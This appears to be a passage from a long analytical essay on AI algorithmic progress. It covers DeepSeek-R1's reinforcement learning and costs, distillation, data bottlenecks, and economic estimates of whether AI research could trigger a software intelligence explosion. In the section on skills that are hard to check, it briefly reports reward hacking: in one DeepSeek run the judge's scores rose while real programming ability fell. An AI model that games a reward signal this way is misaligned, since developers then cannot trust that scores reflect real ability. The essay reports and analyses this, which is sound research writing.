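The experiments are good evidence that scale matters, but weak evidence for any particular number. The figure of 352 is an extrapolation. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figure assumes that the curves continue unchanged as compute grows by a further factor of more than 100,000. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a small error in b would change the result a lot, and that nobody has tuned LSTMs at large scale as carefully as transformers. They also didn't test better training data, which Epoch AI thinks explains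 much of the progress. Epoch AI also notes that models recently improved over a year in which training compute hardly grew.

### Byrnes's accounting

Byrnes relies heavily on Gundlach and colleagues' measurements, but uses them to argue about how much there was to discover. He estimates that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, changes to the core learning method have made training only about ten times as efficient since 2018, a gain of roughly 30% a year. He attributes the remaining progress to better data, methods for handling long documents, hardware-specific tuning, and additions such as reinforcement learning that he doesn't count as efficiency.

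Engineers have to keep tuning the code because the hardware keeps changing, but each round can gain only so much, since no program can use more than 100% of a chip's speed. Byrnes thinks these repeated gains mislead people who quote fast rates of progress, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' speed, then buys more chips and drops to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then get back to 60%. They may call this a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, but anyone who also counts the additional chips as if they had run at 60% from the start has counted the gain twice.

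As a check, Byrnes breaks down the roughly 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2, from $43,000 to $73 in January 2026. He suggests factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for tuning and 8 for better data. These multiply to the right total, but he chose them to fit it and didn't test them separately. He also says he has no experience of training language models and wrote the essay quickly. One reader of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* objected that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which lets a small model match a larger one trained without it and so saves compute by any ordinary definition.

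The two readings have different consequences. Gundlach and colleagues warn that progress in algorithms could slow if compute stops growing. Byrnes concludes that researchers get close to the best possible version of a method fairly quickly, which supports his expectation that a new, brain-like method would need little further research. The history of language models fits his view only if better data and tuning don't count as research on the method. Companies paid for both, and his brain-like AI would avoid the cost of data only if it could learn without large collections of text. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds that dependence on scale could support an argument for or against a software intelligence explosion, depending on the rest of the model.

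### Who pays for the first one

A company that follows the leaders can avoid much of the cost of exploration. It can read their papers, hear rumours about what worked, study how their models behave, or train on those models' answers. Anthropic says that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Denain and Wu note that followers should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of their compute on final runs. MiniMax's share of 22.6% fits this, but Z.ai's 12.3% is barely above OpenAI's, so the evidence is weak.

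The evidence that finished models can be copied cheaply is stronger. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer GPU were a year or less behind the frontier on several tests. Training costs can also fall sharply. The final training run of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Llama 3.1-405B took 30.8 million on faster chips. But Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* says DeepSeek's most useful innovations worked best at scale, so even this saving required a large cluster.

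Reaching a new level of ability with language models costs more each time, and the code is a negligible part of that cost. Reaching an old level costs less each year, and training a GPT-2 now costs less than a restaurant meal for two. If AGI followed the same pattern, its first developer would pay for years of failed experiments as well as the successful run. A company that copied it two years later might pay for little more than one training run, at a price between those in the first and last rows of the efficiency table.

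## DeepSeek-R1: adding reasoning to a finished model

Once a company has paid for a base model, it can sometimes add an important new ability for a small fraction of the original cost. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published an unusually detailed example. It released the language model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and the reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Both used the same base model, and the computing for the extra training that produced R1 cost about $294,000.

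### How R1-Zero learned

DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) first describes an experimental version, R1-Zero. To make it, DeepSeek took V3's base model and gave it problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic whose answers a computer could check. For example, a program compared the model's final answers to mathematics problems with the known answers, and ran the code it wrote for programming problems on a set of tests. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in a marked section before the answer. It did not show the model how to reason or grade the individual steps.

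The model attempted each question 16 times, and training compared each attempt with the others:

A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Here r is the attempt's reward, and A determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of that attempt's text. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so A is +1.73 for each right attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. Two other terms in the full formula keep any one step from changing the model too much. DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps with 32 questions each, or about 5.3 million attempts.

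If all 16 attempts fail, they receive the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question. The base model therefore has to succeed occasionally for the method to work. A model that solves a problem 15% of the time has a 93% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, while one that solves it 0.1% of the time has less than a 2% chance.

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. As the model rechecked its work more often, its answers grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common.

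DeepSeek had first tried the method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Their answers grew longer and more repetitive, but their AIME scores didn't meaningfully improve. The method worked on models with 32 billion parameters or more. It later worked on a 7-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, so the base model's earlier training matters as well as its size.

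Unlike AlphaZero, which learned chess from scratch, R1-Zero started from a model that had already been trained on many examples of reasoning. V3's base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including a lot of mathematics and code, with many worked solutions. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek accepts that its model may have learned from them indirectly.

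### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was difficult to use. It mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was poor at writing and general questions. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained it on a few thousand readable examples. These came largely from R1-Zero's correct answers, which human annotators and V3 rewrote in a more natural style. DeepSeek then ran another round of reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for staying in one language.

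DeepSeek then used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 correct worked solutions. It added 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing and translation, and trained the base model on all of them. A last round of reinforcement learning covered both checkable problems and general requests. For the general requests, separate models scored the answers for helpfulness and safety.

The table gives scores from the paper, in per cent. The V3 column is for the ordinary chat model that DeepSeek built on the same base.

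| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces (human programmers beaten) | 58.7 | 80.4 | 96.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 49.6 | 12.2 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |
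| AlpacaEval 2.0 (writing and open questions) | 70.0 | 24.7 | 87.6 |

DeepSeek had already trained V3 on the output of an early R1-type model, so V3 isn't a pure baseline for measuring what R1's reasoning training added. R1 also solved 75% of the problems in the 2025 AIME, which took place after its training, so it hadn't simply memorised old competition answers. R1's scores were close to the best in the world in January 2025, but the leading models of 2026 are far ahead.

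### What the published costs cover

DeepSeek prices its computing at $2 an hour for an H800, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. R1-Zero trained on 512 of these chips for 198 hours, which comes to $202,000. Creating the training examples for R1 cost $10,000, and training R1 itself cost $82,000, bringing the total to $294,000.

That sum leaves out the base model. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts V3's final training at 2.788 million GPU-hours, or $5.576 million, nearly all of it for the base model. The figure is plausible, since *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts about 2.5 million GPU-hours from the model's size and the amount of training text. Final training for V3 and R1 together therefore cost about $5.9 million, of which R1 accounted for 5%.

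The V3 report says its total excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The R1 total likewise has no entry for the trials on smaller models, or for two approaches that DeepSeek abandoned. In one, a second model graded every step of the reasoning, but it was hard to define a step or tell whether it was right. The other was a search like AlphaZero's, which got stuck because a text can continue in far more ways than a board game can.

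Salaries are missing too. The R1 paper credits nearly 200 people. If each had spent three months on the project at $100,000 a year, their pay would have totaled nearly $5 million, more than 16 times the cost of R1's computing.

The rental price also assumes that somebody has already bought the cluster. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which would cost $61 million at an assumed $30,000 each. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company's problem was the bans on shipping advanced chips and had never been money.

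Final runs took 10–23% of research and training compute at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied. If DeepSeek's share was similar, its $5.9 million of final training implies a total of roughly $26 million to $59 million with the missing experiments included, before salaries. DeepSeek's figures are therefore good evidence that a new skill can be cheap to add for a company that already has a strong base model, a cluster and an experienced team. They don't show that anyone could have built R1 from scratch for $6 million, let alone for $294,000.

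### Distillation and cheap copies

R1 was soon used for distillation, which means training smaller models on a larger model's answers. In reinforcement learning, a model learns only whether each attempt was right or wrong, whereas a distilled example shows it the whole solution. DeepSeek's examples averaged about 5,400 tokens, and the smaller model could learn from every token.

DeepSeek trained six open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on R1's 800,000 examples. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%. When DeepSeek instead trained a model of the same size directly with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, that model scored 47.0%.

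DeepSeek doesn't say what the distillation cost, but the examples contained about 4.3 billion tokens, and DeepSeek trained each model on them two or three times. At six FLOP per parameter per token, training the 32-billion-parameter model took roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. That would have cost between $1,100 and $1,700 at the 2025 price of $200,000 for 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

Other researchers spent even less. In January 2025 Jiayi Pan and colleagues released TinyZero, which applied R1-Zero's method to a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. For under $30, the model learned Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions paired with reasoning written by Google's Gemini. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about $21 at $3 per chip-hour, and roughly doubled the model's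 AIME score.

| Result | Compute cost | Trained models it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | $5.6 million | An early R1-type model, for the last stage |
| R1, including R1-Zero | $294,000 | V3 and its base model |
| Distilled 32-billion-parameter model | $1,100–1,700 (estimate) | Qwen and R1 |
| TinyZero | Under $30 | Qwen |
| s1 | About $21 | Qwen and Gemini |

Alibaba reports training this generation of Qwen on up to 18 trillion tokens. At the same price per FLOP, training on that much text would have cost about $216,000 for TinyZero's base model and $2.3 million for s1's. TinyZero's $30 was therefore less than a seven-thousandth of the cost of its base, and it paid for training on one arithmetic game.

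Distilled models also have trouble surpassing the larger model they learn from. DeepSeek concludes that new advances may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning, which cost more than distillation.

### Skills that are hard to check

AlphaZero practised in a perfect simulator, and R1-Zero trained on problems with known answers. Many skills can't be trained in either way. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because a program couldn't easily tell whether they were correct. It also did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long to run, and it says this is why R1 improved only slightly there.

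Writing has no answer key either, so DeepSeek trained a judge model on 66,000 pairs of answers that V3 had ranked. A model trained against such a judge may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. In one of DeepSeek's runs, the judge's scores kept rising while the model got worse at programming problems. DeepSeek therefore used such judges only in the last 400 steps of R1's training.

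If most jobs resemble writing more than competition mathematics, each may need its own examples, tests or expert judgements. The cost of adding a skill would then depend mainly on the supply of these.

### Would a shortage of data stop an intelligence explosion?

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data limits would slow a software intelligence explosion but not prevent it. The first of four objections it answers is that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job. Forethought expects AI systems to improve AI research first, and to use that research to design a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does. This method should work outside the data centre, because learning methods transfer much better than trained models, as AlphaZero showed. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, AI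 would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from.

Another objection is that AI has relied on ever more training data, which can't keep growing at the same rate. Forethought answers that software progress means getting the same ability from less data and compute, and that researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments.

The objection about quality is harder to answer, because companies now improve their data by paying human experts, and humans can't demonstrate skills beyond the human level. AI systems would have to create better examples themselves, perhaps by thinking about each one for a long time. Forethought thinks this would slow every stage by about the same proportion. Suppose one stage would have taken four months and the next stage one month. If both take 50% longer, they last six months and six weeks, so progress still accelerates.

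Newly invented techniques raise a similar problem. Today's models were trained on millions of articles, discussions and programs that explain or use the transformer, but no such material would exist for a technique that an AI had just invented. The AI would have to produce a large body of teaching material for its successors, or find a way to learn from less. Forethought calls this extra work a "paradigm tax" and again expects it to slow progress without stopping the acceleration. Overall, Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

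The last two replies depend on the delay staying roughly proportional. If the first stage took 1.5 times as long and the second took six times as long, both would last six months and the acceleration would disappear. Forethought gives reasons to expect a constant proportional delay, but has no measurements from systems that have passed the human level.

The argument is also mostly about what happens after AI has matched people at AI research. Forethought accepts that a lack of data could significantly delay that point, because there is plenty of code to learn from but little record of how good researchers choose what to try. It says current models learn from 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. One reader suggested that an explosion might not be possible until AI can learn from about as few examples as people do, since researchers have to keep updating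 their judgement as their field changes. If so, the efficient learning method that Forethought expects the explosion to produce would have to come before the explosion, and people would have to pay for much of the search for it.

Companies might also refuse to share their records. Forethought thinks AI companies could offer them enough money, or train a private model for each one, but it gives an example in which a deal fails. Three firms that supply bread, butter and cheese to the sandwich trade earn $1 each. If all three sell their data, the trade earns $9. If only two sell, it earns $5, and the third firm can demand $4 of that because everyone still needs it. That leaves the two sellers with $1 between them, less than the $2 they earned before. Even an equal split of the $9 gives each firm only $3, so each would rather hold out for the $4.

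### What companies pay for expert data

AI companies are already spending heavily to train models in skills that lack an answer key. Mercor, which hires doctors, lawyers and other specialists to train AI, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to Zhidongxi's *The AI "data factory" behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that develop foundation models, the large general models behind most AI products. Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors.

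*This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) describes one of them, Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. She asks a model questions as a patient or doctor might, then corrects answers that are misleading, alarmist or unsafe. Mercor pays its specialists up to hundreds of dollars an hour. An analyst at the research firm PitchBook told Gold that this industry was worth at least $17 billion.

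If an expert at $150 an hour had spent an hour on this kind of judgement for each of the 5.3 million attempts in R1-Zero's training, the marking would have cost about $800 million. Experts can instead write a marking guide for a model to apply, which is far cheaper but brings back the risk of reward hacking. They can also produce examples for the model in training to imitate. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models, the spreadsheets that bankers use to value companies. If each had worked 200 hours, their fees would have come to about $3 million, ten times R1's computing bill.

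Companies also buy training environments, which are simulated workplaces where an AI practises a task and a program scores the result. In July 2026, Mercor bought Deeptune, a company that builds them (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). Once built, an environment can score millions of attempts, so its cost per attempt may be very low. The industry's total spending on environments is less clear. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI companies pay American data-labelling firms about $500 million a year, but that figure covers every kind of data.

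Forethought points out that vendors' revenues overstate what companies spend on top-level expertise, because they include profit margins, simpler work and sales to other customers. Even so, the AI companies are running development projects for particular professions. These closely resemble the restaurant project that Byrnes said no human restaurateur needs.

### How far the gains spread

These projects would matter less if training in mathematics and programming also made models better at everything else. R1-Zero is a useful test because its reinforcement learning covered only mathematics, programming, science and logic. Some of the benefit spread to other tasks. R1-Zero scored 82.3% on FRAMES, a test of reasoning over long documents, compared with 73.3% for V3. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, it scored 30.3%, up from the base model's 20.1%.

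Other skills barely improved or got worse. R1-Zero was only slightly better than V3 at repairing real software and far worse at editing code, although both tasks are similar to the programming problems it had practised. It also followed format instructions less well than its own base model, scoring 46.6% against 58.6%. R1 reversed most of these losses, but only after DeepSeek had added 200,000 general examples and the judge models to the training.

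R1-Zero is an early model, and companies have since trained on a much wider range of tasks. In September 2026 Forethought still described generalisation from reinforcement learning as "fairly limited", although it cited no measurements. The spending on experts is indirect evidence for the same view, because OpenAI would have had less reason to hire the bankers if training on mathematics had made models good at banking. But experts also write the tests of whether a model is good at banking, and a company would need those tests even if the model had learned banking without being trained on it.

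## Four AI companies, 2014–2024: can research effort replace chips?

AI companies pay researchers to think of improvements, and they buy chips to test those ideas. A program that could do AI research would replace the researchers, and its owner could run as many copies as the available chips allowed. But testing the copies' ideas would still require chips, and experiments already use much of AI companies' research compute.

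If good researchers can get by with fewer or smaller tests, a huge AI workforce could keep speeding up progress without more chips, which would be a software intelligence explosion. But if every important idea needs a large test, most of that workforce would soon be waiting for chips. Nobody has had an almost unlimited supply of researchers, so the evidence comes from how companies have combined people and compute.

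### How research can speed itself up

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains the feedback with a simplified example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. The easiest ideas are gone, so the next doubling takes more papers. If it takes six, two researchers need three months to write them. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing.

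Now suppose that the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half. The second then lasts six weeks, the third lasts about five, and each later doubling is shorter still. Mathematically, software becomes infinitely good after eight months. Real software would reach some physical limit first, but nobody knows how far away that limit is.

The two cases differ in the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Forethought also counts new abilities, treating an improvement as a doubling if it adds as much to AI's output as running twice as many copies.

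It follows from this definition that total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for software to double once. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But if AI does all the research, and research effort grows in proportion to software efficiency, each doubling also starts with twice the effort. The time it takes, compared with the previous one, is

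2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, so progress accelerates. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, and at r = 0.8 it takes 1.19 times as long. If the first doubling takes three months, the tenth takes about one month at r = 1.2 and more than 14 months at r = 0.8.

In the formula, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In practice, they duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) allows for this by multiplying the exponent by p, the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the number of researchers working in parallel doubles. Its central estimate for p is 0.3, which also allows for compute's role in research. With r kept at 1.2, each doubling still takes less time than the last, but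 only 3% less, and the tenth takes 2.2 months instead of one.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. For example, the typical algorithm became about 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 4, though Forethought urges particular caution with this figure.

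More careful studies by Epoch AI cover narrower fields. Their central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of planning within fixed limits), and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. In two of these areas, the 90% interval extends well below 1. Ho and Whitfill also had to measure research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each area, which leaves out anyone in a neighbouring field whose ideas helped.

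A bigger problem is that all these figures come from years when researchers were getting more and more compute. Some of the progress credited to people may have come from their chips, and some of the best ideas, such as the transformer, are worth much more on large computers. Forethought had raised its overall estimate of r to between 1 and 4 to allow for new abilities and for improvements made after the first stage of training, then cut it to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where compute stops growing. That range includes both outcomes in the simplified example.

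### The ceiling set by a fixed stock of chips

Extra bakers help a bakery with one oven until the oven is always full. Economists describe this kind of situation with a production function:

R = (αL^ρ + (1 − α)K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here R is the amount of research done, L is research labour, K is compute, and α is the weight given to labour. The number ρ determines how readily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and more labour can keep increasing the amount of research. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either eventually stops progress from speeding up.

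To find the limit, set L and K to 1 at the start and α to 0.5, so that R is also 1. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With unlimited labour, only the compute term remains:

R = 0.5^(1/ρ)

At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the ceiling is 2, so an infinite number of perfect researchers would only double the pace of research. At σ ≈ 0.83, ρ is −0.2 and the ceiling is 32. The table shows how quickly research approaches these limits.

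| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 1 million times | 2.0 times | 24 times | 1,000 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | 32 times | No ceiling |

Progress would soon slow again after reaching the ceiling, because once extra labour stops helping, research effort stays fixed while new ideas keep getting harder to find.

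According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), economists' estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy imply ceilings between about 2 and 100. Epoch AI used a σ of 0.7, measured in American manufacturing, to argue that a software intelligence explosion would stall before software became ten times as efficient. But AI research may be quite unlike manufacturing, so the next step was to estimate σ for AI companies.

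### What the four companies did

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first such estimate. They also worked out that if σ is below 1, an intelligence explosion can happen only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case human researchers could set one off without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Their method relies on prices. A company that wants as much research as possible for its money will use more of whichever input has become cheaper, and how far it shifts depends on σ:

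log(K/H) = σ × log(w/c) + constant

K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is their average pay, and c is the price of compute. If compute became half as expensive relative to staff, a company would use six times as much compute per employee with a σ of 2.58, and the same amount as before with a σ of zero.

Whitfill and Wu's data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They took staff numbers from a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other employees, and compute prices from the rental rates of the GPUs each company was probably using. They found reliable pay figures in DeepMind's accounts and OpenAI's early accounts as a non-profit, and used job advertisements, salary websites and news reports for the rest.

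Their first estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. If that is right, a large supply of AI researchers could keep accelerating progress with the same chips, as long as ideas don't get harder to find too quickly.

As companies train larger models, experiments at close to full size also take more compute, so progress may depend on how many of these experiments a company can run. Whitfill and Wu then replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which they calculated by dividing research compute by the compute used for training. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company also runs more large experiments.

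Both results come from the same 27 observations. Compute became far cheaper relative to staff, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as they would if it could replace people. But the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than pay, and companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they couldn't replace large experiments with people.

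Whitfill and Wu repeated the calculation in several ways.

| Data or method | σ with compute as the input | σ with frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Allowing for outside influences on pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

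They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every test, but the 0.89 in the last row is below the threshold of 1. It implies a ceiling of about 325 times the starting pace, whereas 2.58 implies none. The margin of error around 0.89 includes 1, so the test doesn't show that a ceiling exists, but the more favourable result does depend on how they priced the chips.

### What the data cannot settle

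Research compute is the weakest figure because the companies don't publish it. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs made up less than a tenth of OpenAI's spending that year, which would make research compute several times larger than training compute.

The exact fraction wouldn't affect the estimates if it had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. Assuming a constant fraction also means assuming a constant number of frontier experiments, because that number is research compute divided by training compute. The second calculation is meant to measure how companies respond to the price of experiments, yet it assumes that the number of experiments never changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the result badly wrong.

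Companies also bought chips because they had discovered that larger models worked better, and they would have wanted more compute even if its price had stayed the same. With so few observations, Whitfill and Wu can't fully separate this motive from a response to prices. Even perfect records for these years would come from companies with thousands of employees at most, so they couldn't show what the equivalent of a million researchers would do with the same chips.

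The dispute between the two estimates depends on whether researchers can use small tests to predict how a method will perform at full size. If they can, the first estimate is closer to the truth. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, but some ideas that did well in small tests failed in large ones.

### Davidson's reply to the compute objection

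Tom Davidson, who co-wrote both of Forethought's earlier reports on the subject, thinks any ceiling is probably high. In Forethought's research note, he argues that estimates from the rest of the economy are a poor guide. They mostly come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas an explosion would multiply research labour by thousands or millions. They also measure the effect of more workers, but not of cleverer or faster ones. These are good reasons to distrust the estimates, although the first would apply equally if the true ceiling were lower than they imply.

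He also expects companies to adapt. Estimates of σ over long periods tend to be higher, possibly because businesses eventually reorganise to make use of whatever they have plenty of. That can take people decades, but Davidson thinks fast AI workers could reorganise AI research within days or weeks. They could check each experiment for bugs before running it, stop unpromising experiments early, or put more effort into improvements that need little compute, and only one of these approaches has to work.

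Davidson's most interesting argument is that the supply of experiments can grow even if the supply of chips doesn't. When training becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability. A sceptic can answer that better algorithms raise the frontier by the same proportion, so the number of frontier-sized experiments stays the same. Davidson replies that this number has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's total supply of AI compute, yet algorithms kept improving.

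This is evidence against a σ close to zero. It is less useful for deciding between 0.8 and 1.2, because the number of researchers rose over the same period and larger computers made some ideas more valuable.

Davidson also doubts that trillions of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress less than tenfold, and he thinks even a 30-fold limit is somewhat too low. He bases this judgement on conversations with AI researchers and his own list of what they could do with abundant labour. He concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. In that range, a thousandfold increase in labour speeds up research by a factor of between 10 and 32, so compute would become a serious limit only later. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could deliver the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year.

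### Forecasts of the speed and size

Davidson and Thomas Houlden used these ideas to make the forecast in Forethought's later report. They imagined a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. They ran many simulations with different values for the main unknowns.

| Unknown | Low | Median | High |
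|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research effort, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Possible efficiency gain before reaching the limit | 10⁶ | 10¹¹ | 10¹⁶ |

The median estimate for r starts from 1.4, the value for image recognition, and doubles because more efficient training also produces more capable models. Improvements made after initial training raise it to 4. It then falls to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing, and to 1.7 because there would be no new, larger computers to make further easy discoveries possible. A last deduction, for ideas that people will have used up by 2030, brings it to 1.2. Slightly different judgements at any of these steps could have put the median below 1.

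Davidson and Houlden estimate that software improvements alone have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of recent AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. They say they have little confidence in the exact numbers.

The forecast assumes a σ of 1, so it sets no ceiling on how much extra labour can speed up research. With equal weights for labour and compute, an eightfold speed-up is impossible if σ is 0.75 or less. At σ = 0.5, even 900 times as much labour doesn't quite double the pace. Davidson and Houlden took account of interviews for *AI 2027*, in which AI researchers thought having a tenth of the compute would slow their progress by 40%, and they start their range for the immediate speed-up at 2. But the later acceleration still depends on σ being about 1, so the forecast largely leaves out the outcome that Whitfill and Wu's second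 estimate supports.

Progress could also be fast for a while without accelerating. In Forethought's first report, Daniel Eth and Davidson work through a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows with each doubling, but software still becomes about 30 times as good in just under a year.

### The assessment by Chan and colleagues

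The most prominent recent assessment is the September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They think AI companies are on track to automate most of their research within a few years, and that a software intelligence explosion could follow. Eth and Davidson are also authors, so the paper isn't an independent check on Forethought's work.

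Chan and colleagues think the evidence on r favours an explosion, but they describe the evidence on compute as mixed. They accept that an explosion looks impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier models. They add that some research tasks may be hard to automate, and that a large training run can take three months or more, however quickly the AI researchers think.

They calculate that, with Ho and Whitfill's average figures and no shortage of compute, software progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. This depends on the unusual assumption that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2.6, which implies that each researcher becomes more productive as others are added. Whitfill and Wu assume that the pace can at most double. With the same r but Forethought's p of 0.3, reaching a tenfold pace would take about six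 years and 40 doublings of software efficiency, a trillionfold gain that exceeds Forethought's median estimate of what is possible.

OpenAI's chips can produce around 10 trillion tokens a day. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, this output would be equivalent to the work of between 2 million and 200 million researchers. However, a chip running an AI researcher can't run an experiment at the same time. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. These reports would supply much of the information that Whitfill and Wu had to guess.

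### Efficiency and capability

Estimates of r usually treat AI researchers as interchangeable, so that enough mediocre ones can do the work of a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026) drops this assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

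An intelligence explosion requires AI to become more efficient and to do more tasks. If AI becomes very efficient but still can't do certain tasks, the people who do them limit the pace of the whole project. If it learns to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, its owner has to spread the same chips over more work. Tadepalli therefore calculates a separate return for each kind of improvement, and both have to be above 1 for an explosion.

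Tadepalli compares growth in efficiency, at about 2.5-fold a year, with growth in research staff at leading AI companies, at about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two continuous growth rates is 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07, which is barely enough. Ho and Whitfill's figure for language models is much higher, at 1.89, but their estimate is about training, while Tadepalli mainly measures how efficiently models run.

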